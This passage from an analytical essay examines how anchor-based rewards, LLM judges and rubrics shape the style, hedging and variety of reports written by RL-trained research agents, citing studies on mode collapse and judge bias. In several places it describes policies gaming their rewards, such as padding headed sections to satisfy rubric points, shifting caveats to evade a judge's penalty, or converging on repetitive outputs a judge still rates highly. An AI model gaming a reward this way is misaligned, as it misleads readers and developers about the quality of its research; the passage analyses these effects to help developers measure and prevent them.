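Reports can also share a layout because the developer asked for it. The prompt for *O-Researcher* requires an introduction, body, conclusion and references, although its judge has no anchor. Its workflow also divides each question into subtasks and combines the answers, which may encourage one section per subtask. The formatting reward doesn't favor any arrangement of headings or bullets, since it checks only that the tags marking each step are closed and that the output contains a tag for the final answer.

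If every report in a group follows such an instruction, GRPO has no difference in layout to reinforce. But if only half follow it and the judge scores those higher, training can reinforce a layout that came from the prompt.

A developer could separate these causes by training two policies from the same starting policy, with the same prompt but anchors in different layouts. Any features that both policies gain would come from the prompt, the judge or the training method. If each policy moves towards its own anchor's layout, the anchors must be causing that change.

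Strong models may have little to gain from general tidiness. *DEER*, a benchmark that scores expert reports on seven dimensions, gave 16 systems between 6.65 and 8.11 for format and style, but only 4.22 to 5.54 for fulfilling the request. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.90 for format without search or extended reasoning, while OpenAI's deep research agent scored 7.51.

Formatting and research did not always improve together, either. Qwen3-235B's format score fell from 7.92 with reasoning alone to 7.05 as a deep research agent, while its score on the dimension covering factual accuracy and citation support rose from 1.14 to 6.44. This supports the objection that style has little room to improve, though a policy could still replace one tidy layout with another.

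### When hedging is part of the research

Hedging can make a report more or less accurate, but adding bullet points doesn't. A reader can learn from a calibrated statement of doubt which claim is uncertain and why, as with the survey's missing buildings in the prose example. A stock caveat, such as the advice to interpret findings with caution, fits any report and gives the reader nothing to check.

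Comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged claims can show whether the hedges are informative, which a count of hedging phrases can't. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and 7 are wrong. If it hedges 10 claims and 4 of those are wrong, the error rate is 40% for hedged claims and 10% for the rest, so the hedges help the reader decide what to check. If it instead hedges 20 claims at random, the expected error rate is 17.5% in both groups, so the hedges don't help the reader even though there are twice as many.

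Scorers may penalise useful expressions of doubt as well as formulaic hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined preference data of the type that developers use to train reward models and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) found a similar bias in language models. The judges it tested, including GPT-4o, tended to give answers lower scores when they contained phrases expressing confidence or doubt, and the penalty was larger for doubt.

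Neither Soumik nor Lukassen and colleagues tested hedging, so these two studies are still the most direct evidence. Chatbot Arena's operators, now called Arena, later added emoji and tone to their statistical model, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Neutral (calm and factual) answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

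This analysis is also observational, and it isn't direct evidence about hedging because a neutral answer can be completely confident. It does suggest that a reward model trained on these votes would not favour the neutral tone that suits a research report.

A hedged anchor could pull the policy the other way. Suppose the policy uses $h$ hedges per claim and the anchor uses $h_a$. The judge's dislike of hedging costs $kh$, and a reward for resemblance deducts $c(h - h_a)^2$. The best rate of hedging is then

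$$h^* = h_a - \frac{k}{2c}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $h_a = 0.5$, $k = 0.1$ and $c = 0.2$, the best rate is 0.25. A policy that starts at 0.1 would learn to hedge more, and one that starts at 0.4 would learn to hedge less, even though the judge and the anchor are the same. The direction therefore can't be predicted from the anchor alone, and a developer has to measure it.

A relative reward may not push the policy towards the anchor at all. If the judge penalizes hedging, the anchor's caveats lower the anchor's own score, and the policy scores best by hedging as little as possible. The anchor would encourage hedging only if the judge treated the anchor's caution as the right standard for the question.

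In both cases, a RACE judge can't easily tell whether a caveat is justified, because it can't open the sources. The policy might then remove a specific caveat that the evidence justified. Or it might move all its caveats into a standard limitations section, where they lower the score less but are no longer next to the claims they qualify.

### Why a shared structure might help

A common structure can make reports more useful. Someone who reads reports on office vacancies in 20 cities will find the figures faster if they are always in the same place. A missing figure is easier to notice in a table than in a paragraph. Separate bullet points also make it easier to match each claim to its source. If the anchor has a good structure, a policy that copies that structure may be learning something worthwhile, and the judge is right to reward it.

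This argument is strongest for questions of the same type. A comparison of 20 cities and an explanation of why one forecast failed need different structures, and a template that suits the first may break up the reasoning in the second. A developer who wants a standard layout can also ask for it in the prompt, without an anchor in the reward. The prompt is easy to change later, whereas a policy that learned a layout in training may keep using it where it doesn't fit.

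The existing preference data can't show whether readers benefit. Soumik's annotators hardly preferred Markdown, but they were choosing between answers, not using them to complete a task. A better test would present the same findings in the anchor's template and in a structure chosen for the question. Readers of each version would then look for a particular figure, identify a planted error and say how certain the main conclusion is. The template harms the report if its readers make more mistakes or take longer.

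Harm during training would look different, because the findings themselves could change. Warning signs would include more sections with no supported claims, fewer supported claims in reports of the same length, and important evidence left out because it fits under none of the template's headings. For hedging, the sign would be a shrinking gap between the error rates of hedged and unhedged claims.

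## Loss of variety across reports

Stylistic homogenization can only be seen by comparing reports. Training can make reports less varied in three ways. A policy can write nearly the same report every time it gets the same question. It can use the same style for every question. And policies from different developers can come to write alike. Someone who asks each question only once would not see the first kind of repetition, but would notice if reports on law, medicine and office rents all looked the same.

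### Three kinds of variety and how to measure them

Suppose three policies each write two reports on each of two questions, and a developer records the share of words inside lists.

| Policy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Variance within questions | Variance between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 40% | 60%, 80% | 100 | 400 |
| B | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 0 | 400 |
| C | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 100 | 0 |

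For any style feature $s$ and question $q$, the total variance is the sum of these two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = E[\text{Var}(s \mid q)] + \text{Var}(E[s \mid q])$$

Policy B repeats itself but still uses more lists on the second question than on the first. Policy C varies its reports, but its style doesn't depend on the question. To measure variety between models, a developer can have several models answer the same question and calculate how far apart their reports are.

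Most studies compare whole texts instead of single features. In slides for their 2024 study, Kirk and Mediratta list three measures of variety. The first counts distinct n-grams to measure variety of wording. The second uses the distance between sentence embeddings to measure variety of content. The third uses a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Kirk and Mediratta applied these measures to several answers to one prompt and to answers to different prompts. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback left less variety than supervised fine-tuning, but made the models better at handling new kinds of input.

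Content embeddings are a poor way to compare the style of reports on different questions. A report on office vacancies and a report on heart disease will have distant embeddings even if they use headings and bullets in exactly the same way. Comparing their style requires style features or embeddings that capture style but not content.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical responses after post-training. The term usually refers to a loss of variety among responses to the same question, but some researchers also apply it to similarity between models. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs. A policy can have many possible next words at each step and still write the same report every time. The term also implies a standard for how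 much variety there should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses it only when a model's outputs are more alike than those of the target it should match, and finds that some models are instead too varied.

### How a reward concentrates style

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for report $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ the probability that the starting policy writes it, and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the new policy. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting policy, training aims to maximize

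$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Giving report $y$ slightly more probability changes $J$ at the rate

$$R(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta$$

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every report. Otherwise, moving probability from a report with a low rate to one with a high rate would still raise $J$. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

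$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula behind the long-run shares in the earlier toy model.

Suppose the starting policy uses two styles equally often, and reports in one style get 0.1 more reward than otherwise identical reports in the other. The odds of the favored style rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$.

| Penalty | Share of the favored style | Chance that 16 reports all use it |
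|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | below 0.01% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 88.1% | 13% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 99.3% | 90% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every option keeps some probability. This is strictly true, but a style with a share of 0.7% would rarely appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a counterweight to the pressure to concentrate, which comes from maximizing the average reward. Without any penalty, the favored style would take over completely.

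Large differences in research quality don't necessarily weaken this effect. Suppose a report's reward is the sum of its points for style and research, and the research points follow the same distribution in both styles. The average of $e^{R/\beta}$ for each style then contains the same research factor, which cancels when the formula compares the two. The favored style still reaches 88.1% or 99.3%, even if research accounts for most of the variation in scores. The policy also shifts towards better research within both styles.

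The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If a report and its anchor both score 8, a layout that adds 0.3 marks raises the report's RACE score by only about 0.009. At $\beta = 0.05$, that would raise the layout's share from 50% to only about 55%. If the developer used the raw marks as the reward, its share would reach 99.8%. GRPO's normalization removes this difference in scale. If the standard deviation in a group stays at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 becomes 1, and holding the favored style at 88% would take a $\beta$ of about 0.5.

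A judge that slightly favors bold type is enough to create the gap without an anchor, but an anchor could determine which style gets the extra 0.1. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a similar effect with simple statistical distributions. The simulation repeatedly generated data from a model and used a local reference to select which samples to keep for the next round. When the selected samples replaced the old data, the rarest group disappeared at two of the three sample sizes. The paper concludes that selection tends to suppress groups that are rare or far from the reference. Reports are much more complicated than these distributions, so the simulation only illustrates how a reference could determine what survives.

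### Variety within a question during post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three versions of its training. The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the first stage of Think and continued with examples from more sources. RL-Zero used reinforcement learning without training on examples first. At each stage, the models wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, maths, code and stories. The table shows how the average embedding distance between these answers changed, as a percentage of the original model's distance.

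| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

RL-Zero is consistent with the formula, even though Olmo's reinforcement learning is a form of GRPO with no penalty for leaving the starting policy. Most of RL-Zero's rewards depend on whether an answer passes a check, so two correct answers in different styles earn the same reward, and the formula predicts no shift between them. RL-Zero also kept more variety partly because it made more mistakes. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the problems in a school maths test, compared with 93% for Think.

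Some loss of variety is therefore desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks by measuring variety among all answers and then among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of it was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% in maths, but below 10% on one coding test, where the model had mainly stopped producing wrong programs.

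The same distinction matters for research reports. If 16 reports on a city first give several different vacancy rates and later all give the correct one, the loss of variety is an improvement. But correctness can't explain why all 16 would end up with the same six headings.

Karouzos and colleagues found narrowing mostly in content, while wording often became more varied. On story prompts, Think's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a model can evidently vary its phrasing while telling much the same story. But the reinforcement learning stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, while Think's content became slightly more varied. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this stage standardizes the surface of the text. That fits the argument about style, but n-grams don't measure layout or tone, and the reward in this stage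 involved no anchor.

### The same style for different prompts

The best evidence on style comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of human-written stories and compared their continuations with the originals. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written from prompts in workshops and 100 from a public website. Each version wrote five continuations for each of four cut points, and they measured style with embeddings designed to ignore content.

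For the *New Yorker* stories, the table compares the variance in style across stories with the variance among the human originals.

| Version | Variance relative to human writing |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 |

The first drop is hard to interpret. The prompt changed along with the training, since the original model received only the raw story and the later versions received an instruction in chat format. The original model was also far more erratic than human writers, so some of the reduction may have been an improvement. The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO is a cleaner comparison because both versions received the same prompt format. In that step, variance across stories fell by about 42%, and variety among the five continuations of the same opening fell from 0.83 of the original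 model's level to around 0.4.

The models also stopped adapting their style to the type of story. Among the human texts, the largest difference in style between two collections was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions of style. Among the models' texts after the last stage of training, it was 0.01. The equivalent for research reports would be a policy that uses the same format for a legal answer and a market forecast, even though experts in those fields would write differently.

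However, this study covers only stories, and Li, Zhu and colleagues say their data can't show which part of the training caused the change. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, hardly changed the variance. A closeness reward would differ from checkable rewards in the way that matters here, because it would score equally correct texts differently.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose the better one, and DPO trained the policy on the result, so the reward involved no anchor. In one run, the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters each. At the point where a larger judge rated the policy highest, 94% of its stories across different prompts had the same opening line.

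The figure comes from what Raychev and colleagues call a surface audit of stored outputs, which covers only two training settings. They give no comparable figure for the policy before training and measure no aspect of style beyond repeated lines, so the stories could share a first line and otherwise differ. Still, the figure shows that a judge can give high ratings to a policy that has become obviously repetitive. The judge saw only two stories on one prompt at a time, so it could not detect that nearly all the other stories began the same way. A RACE judge has the same limitation, since it reads one new report and one anchor.

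The high rating may not have meant better stories either. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 40 of these stories with stories by a policy trained with a judge that reasoned before choosing. The comparison model chose the repetitive policy's story only 17 times, although 40 comparisons are too few to be conclusive.

### Different models that write alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 25 models, each of which answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

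It is hard to know how similar the answers should have been. Answers to unrelated questions have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be.

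Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to fall into two groups. In their own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. They dispute the claim that there were two main ideas, but not that the answers were concentrated. The other images matter because training or prompting can make them more common again.

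Models can also converge on content while keeping their own habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a distinct set of overused phrases and names for each model, such as the name Elara in stories by Google's Gemma. A rise in similarity between research agents would therefore not be enough to show that they had copied one author's style.

Shared anchors could strengthen this kind of convergence. Suppose there are two styles, and one developer's policy uses the first in 30% of its reports while another's uses it in 70%. If each writes one report, the chance that the styles match is 42%. If both then train with anchors that give the first style an advantage of 0.1, at $\beta = 0.05$, their shares rise to 76% and 94.5%, and the chance of a match rises to 73%. If each developer instead used an anchor in the style its own policy already used more often, the chance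 of a match would fall to about 10%. Anchors can therefore make models' styles diverge too, so convergence across the industry would depend on developers using anchors, or judges, that favor the same styles.

### A preference for familiar text

One explanation for the loss of variety needs neither a flawed algorithm nor an anchor. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers systematically favor familiar text. They call this typicality bias. According to a summary by Analytics Vidhya, they examined nearly 7,000 pairs of answers and found that people preferred the more typical one about 17% to 19% more often, even when both were equally correct. They model the resulting reward as

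$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\pi_0$ is, as before, the starting policy. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common. If two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, the first reaches 69% when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and 88% when $\alpha$ is four times as large. If they start at 50% each, both stay at 50%.

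Human raters have this bias, so a reward model trained on their ratings can learn it. Language models used as judges could also be affected, since Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that language models overrate text they can easily predict. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would also learn their bias.

Typicality bias and an anchor can have opposite effects on how common a style becomes. Suppose the anchor's style starts at 20% of the policy's reports. With typicality bias alone and $\alpha = \beta$, its share falls to about 6%. With no typicality bias and an anchor that adds 0.1 to the reward for that style, its share rises to 65% at $\beta = 0.05$. With both, it ends at about 32%. The most informative style to track would therefore be one that was rare in the starting policy but common in the anchors. If it spreads during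 training, a general preference for familiar text can't be the reason, though the judge might favor the style even without the anchor.

### What carries over to research reports

Together, these studies make it likely that a policy trained on judged reports would lose some variety even without an anchor, so a loss of variety during anchor-based training would be weak evidence that the anchor caused it. The studies don't establish how large the loss would be for research reports, because most of them measured short answers or fiction. Unlike the models in these studies, a research agent may open different pages on each run and find different evidence, which would add variety. But reports with different evidence can still use the same headings, so search protects variety of content better than variety of style.

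Loss of variety could be worse for research agents because they tend to run on large models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared original and instruction-trained versions of Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories, and another model labeled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The variety of labels increased with model size among the original models but usually decreased with size among the instruction-trained ones. Springer and colleagues attribute this decrease to larger models fitting the narrow training examples more closely. The labels mostly describe content, so the result may not hold for layout.

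### If the variety has already gone

The Olmo results suggest an objection to the whole argument. If supervised fine-tuning on model-written reports has already removed most of the variety, reinforcement learning with an anchor has little left to remove. Olmo's Think model lost 62% of its variety while learning from two models, and its variety hardly changed afterwards. The objection is realistic for report writing, since O-Researcher's training began with other models' reports.

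Studies disagree about when the loss usually happens. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, while Olmo's Instruct version lost a good deal at both stages. The amount and range of the training examples probably matter more than the stage. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 short stories spread evenly across 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's own stories covered a wider range when the training stories covered more topics. In another experiment, adding more examples made the model's output less varied.

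Even if the objection is right about variety, an anchor could still change the style. Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning, the policy writes 99% of reports in its teacher's style and 1% in the anchor's, and that the anchor's style then receives 0.1 more reward. The anchor style's share rises to only 7% at $\beta = 0.05$, but to 60% at $\beta = 0.02$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.02$, variety is close to its maximum for two styles, so a developer who measured only variety would see an improvement while the policy moved towards the anchor. At $\beta = 0.01$, variety would be almost the same as before training, although nearly every report had changed style.

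The shift may also take a long time to begin. If 1% of reports have the anchor's style, only about 8% of GRPO groups of eight will contain such a report. If the same model wrote both the fine-tuning reports and the anchors, the shift may not happen, because the policy already writes in the anchor's style. The copying would then have happened during supervised fine-tuning, and removing the anchor from the reward would not undo it.

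However, models can often still produce the lost styles. The Decoder reports that Zhang, Yu and colleagues made a model's creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, without any training, by asking it for several answers with a probability for each. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased variety through prompts. In tests by Springer and colleagues, prompts that asked for several different stories helped but didn't restore the variety of the original models. A policy that nearly always uses one layout can therefore plausibly still produce others, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce layouts that the policy produces.

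### Anchors by several authors

A developer might try to preserve variety by using reference reports written by different models. Whether this works depends on how the developer assigns those models and on the shape of the reward.

Suppose one author puts 20% of its words in lists, another puts 80%, and each writes the anchors for a random half of the questions. A closeness reward deducts points in proportion to the squared difference between the report's share of words in lists and the anchor's. Nothing in a question indicates which author wrote its anchor, so the policy gets the highest average reward by putting 50% of its words in lists every time. Its reports would then be as uniform as if it had copied one author, even though neither author writes that way.

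The result changes if the reward depends only on whether the report matches the anchor's style. If two authors are used equally often, both styles get the same average reward, and the formula leaves the policy's original mix unchanged. If one author writes 70% of the anchors and a match adds 0.1 to the reward, the majority style's average reward is 0.04 higher. A policy that starts with an even split would then use the majority style in 88% of reports at $\beta = 0.02$. Supervised fine-tuning on the same anchors should instead lead towards a 70/30 mix, because it teaches the model to reproduce each style as often as it appears in the examples.

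If one model wrote every legal reference report and another wrote every medical one, the policy could learn a different style for each subject. Its legal reports would come to look alike but would still differ from its medical reports. If each question instead had several reference reports by different models, and the reward were based on the closest match, any of those models' styles would earn the full reward, so the reward would not favor one style over the others.

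With a relative reward, several authors would help only to the extent that the judge favors reports that resemble the anchor beside them.

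## Rewards and tests that separate style from research quality

A developer can change the anchor during training or take it from the policy's own reports, instead of collecting anchors by several authors in advance. Both approaches weaken an outside author's influence, but the judge's preferences about length and format still affect the reward. To reduce that effect, the developer has to base the reward less on the judge's overall assessment and more on specific findings and sound citations.

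### Replacing an anchor when the policy beats it

In *Writing-RL*, the policy receives a reward of 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each writing task has five references, one each from the starting policy, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A judge grades them before training. For each task, the policy starts against the lowest-graded reference and moves up to the next one each time it wins. Because the algorithm never returns to an easier reference, one mistaken verdict can leave the policy facing a reference that is too strong.

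The paper also compares fixed sets of references, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Fixed references | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Starting policy's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Combined set of the best references | 82.51 |

According to the paper, a policy soon beats weak references almost every time, and the rewards then no longer distinguish between its answers. Against the best references, early wins were so rare that learning became unstable, and the model ended up worse than it began. A policy that wins 5% of the time gets as little signal as one that wins 95%, so the difference in results probably depends on when the signal is weak. A policy compared with its own earlier answers starts with a fair chance of winning and can learn a lot before the signal fades, while one compared with the best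 references has little to learn from at the start.

Judging errors also do more damage when wins are rare. If the policy should win 2% of comparisons and the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, about 72% of the wins it is given are mistakes. Training would then mostly reinforce answers that should have lost.

The saturation hardly shows in the final scores. The model trained against its own answers finished only 0.18 points behind the best one, less than the variation between evaluation runs. Replacing references during training also made only a modest difference. It gave an average of 84.49 on three benchmarks, compared with 83.83 for a schedule fixed in advance and 83.41 for no schedule.

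This method may compare a policy's reports with references by four outside authors, in an order that varies by task, so the policy is less likely to settle on one author's style. But if the same model wrote the strongest reference for most tasks, its style could still dominate late in training.

### Comparing the policy with itself

Jia and colleagues use one of the policy's own answers as the reference, rather than one by an outside author. For each prompt, they randomly pick one of the answers the policy has just written and compare the whole group with it. They considered keeping the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but decided it would become too easy to beat as the policy improved.

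A random reference may be unusually good or bad, or contain a superficial pattern that skews the scores. Jia and colleagues therefore keep a group of 16 only if between 4 and 12 answers beat the reference. Even with a perfect scorer and no ties, this rule would discard about 44% of groups, because the reference would often rank near the top or bottom.

This method removes the outside author's style but not the scorer's preferences. Suppose a judge picks a report with bold text over an equally good one without it 70% of the time, and otherwise picks at random.

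| Reference | Bold report wins | Plain report wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside anchor with bold | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Outside anchor without bold | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Policy's own report, half of which use bold | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The reward for using bold is the same in all three cases. Changing the anchor doesn't affect it, and even an anchor in plain prose wouldn't discourage bold type.

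If the judge also favors reports that resemble the reference, comparing the policy's reports with each other will reinforce its most common style. Suppose 70% of the reports use one layout, the rest use another, and matching the reference's layout raises a report's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A report in the common layout then gains 7 points on average, and one in the rarer layout gains 3. The policy's style could therefore narrow without moving towards any outside style.

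### Ranking reports in a tournament

*ArenaRL* addresses a problem with scoring each report separately. As a policy improves, its reports become similar and their scores fall into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In an example from training, scores for the same report varied about as much between repeated gradings as scores for different reports in the group. If the judge's errors are as large as the real differences in quality and both follow a normal distribution, the judge ranks two reports correctly 75% of the time. If the real differences shrink to a third of that size, accuracy falls to 60%.

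GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so errors in the judge's scores can dominate training. *ArenaRL* names length preference and randomness in the judge's output as sources of these errors. Unlike randomness, a length preference pushes every group in the same direction. Style could therefore matter more late in training, when the policy's reports are similar in research quality.

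*ArenaRL* uses comparisons instead. Like *ArenaFlow*, it first compares each report with an anchor that the policy itself wrote, and then holds a knockout tournament. The anchor comparisons determine the seeding, and the top seed meets the bottom seed. The judge makes every comparison in both orders. A report's final place sets its reward, from 1 for the winner down to 0 for last place. The judge also receives the policy's reasoning and tool calls, so it has some evidence of how the policy did the research.

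The paper compared ranking methods on travel planning, not research reports. The last column below leaves out searches for nearby places, one of the five task types.

| Ranking method | Comparisons for 8 plans | Average win rate | Without the search task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Anchor, then knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 23.2% |
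| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% | 24.5% |

The knockout tournament adds 4.7 points to the average, but the whole gain comes from the search task. On the other four tasks, ranking by the anchor alone did slightly better with half the compute, which weakens the case for adding the tournament.

On the paper's own benchmark of 100 research questions, the *ArenaRL* model beat baseline reports 64.3% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a model trained with GRPO on separate scores. These rates count only valid reports. The GRPO model produced valid reports for just 17 questions, against 99 for *ArenaRL*, so some of *ArenaRL*'s advantage was in finishing a report at all. The GRPO judge was also given only the final answers, so the two runs differed in more than the ranking method. One of the two evaluation judges had also judged *ArenaRL*'s training, though the judges and human evaluators agreed in 73.9%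 of cases.

One drawback of ranking is that it ignores how much the reports differ in quality. If eight reports are equally good, the tournament still puts them in order, and the winner gets an advantage of about 1.53. If the judge separates them by layout, layout is reinforced as strongly as a major discovery would be in another group.

### Rubrics written by experts or learned from their choices

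A rubric can limit the judge's freedom if it specifies findings, but a model-written rubric may carry over the habits of the model that wrote it. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise DeepResearch Bench for this, arguing that model-written rubrics and reference reports make evaluation circular and leave too little room for human oversight. They also object to simplistic measures of overlap with a reference, but RACE's judge compares quality instead. Their concern about circularity is stronger, since Gemini 2.5 Pro originally wrote the anchors, set the criteria and did the judging.

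Sharma and colleagues instead offer a benchmark of 101 tasks with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. They had the criteria written from scratch because reviewers who only check a model's rubric may stay too close to it. One expert drafted the task and rubric, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. The experts had strong technical backgrounds but were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each task. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per task, so writing rubrics this way for 1,000 training questions would take roughly 28,000 hours.

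In one task, a policy writes a report on whether social media has been good or bad for society. The report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing government responses, and loses 4 for sweeping claims without citations. The policy could earn the 5 points by giving each area a headed section, even one with little evidence. The penalty makes this riskier. If an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of earning the 3 points and a 20% chance of triggering the penalty, adding it lowers the expected score by 0.2. Without the penalty, the paragraph would raise the expected score by 0.6, so a rubric that only gives points tends to reward length.

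Choosing between two reports is much quicker than writing a rubric. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three votes on each pair. The researchers then trained a model to write rubrics, giving most of the reward when a judge using the model's rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher.

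On new pairs of reports, the trained model's rubrics picked the preferred one 65.7% of the time. GPT-5's rubrics did so 60.8% of the time, and a general rubric written by people 48.8%, no better than guessing. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, so the trained rubrics came fairly close to human consistency.

The difference was larger when the researchers used the rubrics to train a research agent. Its RACE score rose from 41.8 to 49.3 with the trained rubrics, but only to 43.4 with GPT-5's. Readability rose by 6.3 points and comprehensiveness by 9.4, so the agent improved in both presentation and apparent coverage. However, the final test compared the agent's reports with Gemini's anchors.

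The rubric writer's reward doesn't depend on why the experts preferred a report. If they usually chose longer reports, or ones with clearer headings, a rubric that rewards those features would do well. A developer could weaken the link between style and expert preference by selecting pairs so that the preferred report is longer only half the time, and has more headings and bullets only half the time.

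### Rubrics built from evidence

In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics worked clearly better than having a judge compare answers directly with a reference answer only when the model that wrote the rubrics had also seen reference answers. A rubric writer therefore needs good information about what an answer should contain.

*DEEPRUBRIC* builds its rubrics from source documents. A language model starts with a broad topic, divides it into narrower questions and looks for documents that answer each one. It repeats this for up to three levels, producing a tree of questions with supporting evidence. The model then writes the training question and its rubric from this tree, and a second model checks that they match. A rubric has seven criteria on average. About 58% are factual and come with supporting documents, and the rest concern reasoning, such as whether the report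 compares two findings.

To test whether the tree helps, the researchers kept the training questions the same and changed only the rubrics. After 75 training steps, the average score on three benchmarks was 67.1 with the tree-based rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics the model wrote after searching for documents. Dividing the topic into parts apparently produced more useful rubrics than retrieving a few passages did.

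A more direct test comes close to separating accuracy from style. The researchers replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors, such as a wrong name or date. The rest of the text stayed the same, so each altered copy had almost the same length, layout and tone as the original. The original scored higher in 93.9% of pairs under the tree-based rubrics and in 86.8% under the search-based rubrics.

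This test doesn't show whether a better layout would also raise the score, so a developer needs a second set of pairs with the same facts in different layouts. If five errors lower a report's score by 0.4 marks and a plainer layout lowers it by 0.3, layout affects the score nearly as much as five errors do. Running both tests on a RACE judge before training would take much less compute than a full training run.

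Reinforcement learning with the tree-based rubrics raised RACE scores for comprehensiveness from 33.8 to 41.7 and for insight from 36.0 to 41.8, but for readability only from 40.1 to 42.5. This suggests that the research improved more than the presentation, although a judge biased toward length might also score longer reports higher on comprehensiveness.

The rubrics can still encourage a template. A policy could satisfy most of the factual criteria by giving each likely subquestion its own short section, without connecting the sections. The reasoning criteria discourage this, but the judge has no documents to check the reasoning against and may accept a paragraph that only sounds analytical. The rest of the reward covers citations, searching and format. The format part, worth 0.2, checks technical markers in the output, so it doesn't favor particular headings.

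### Rubrics that change during training

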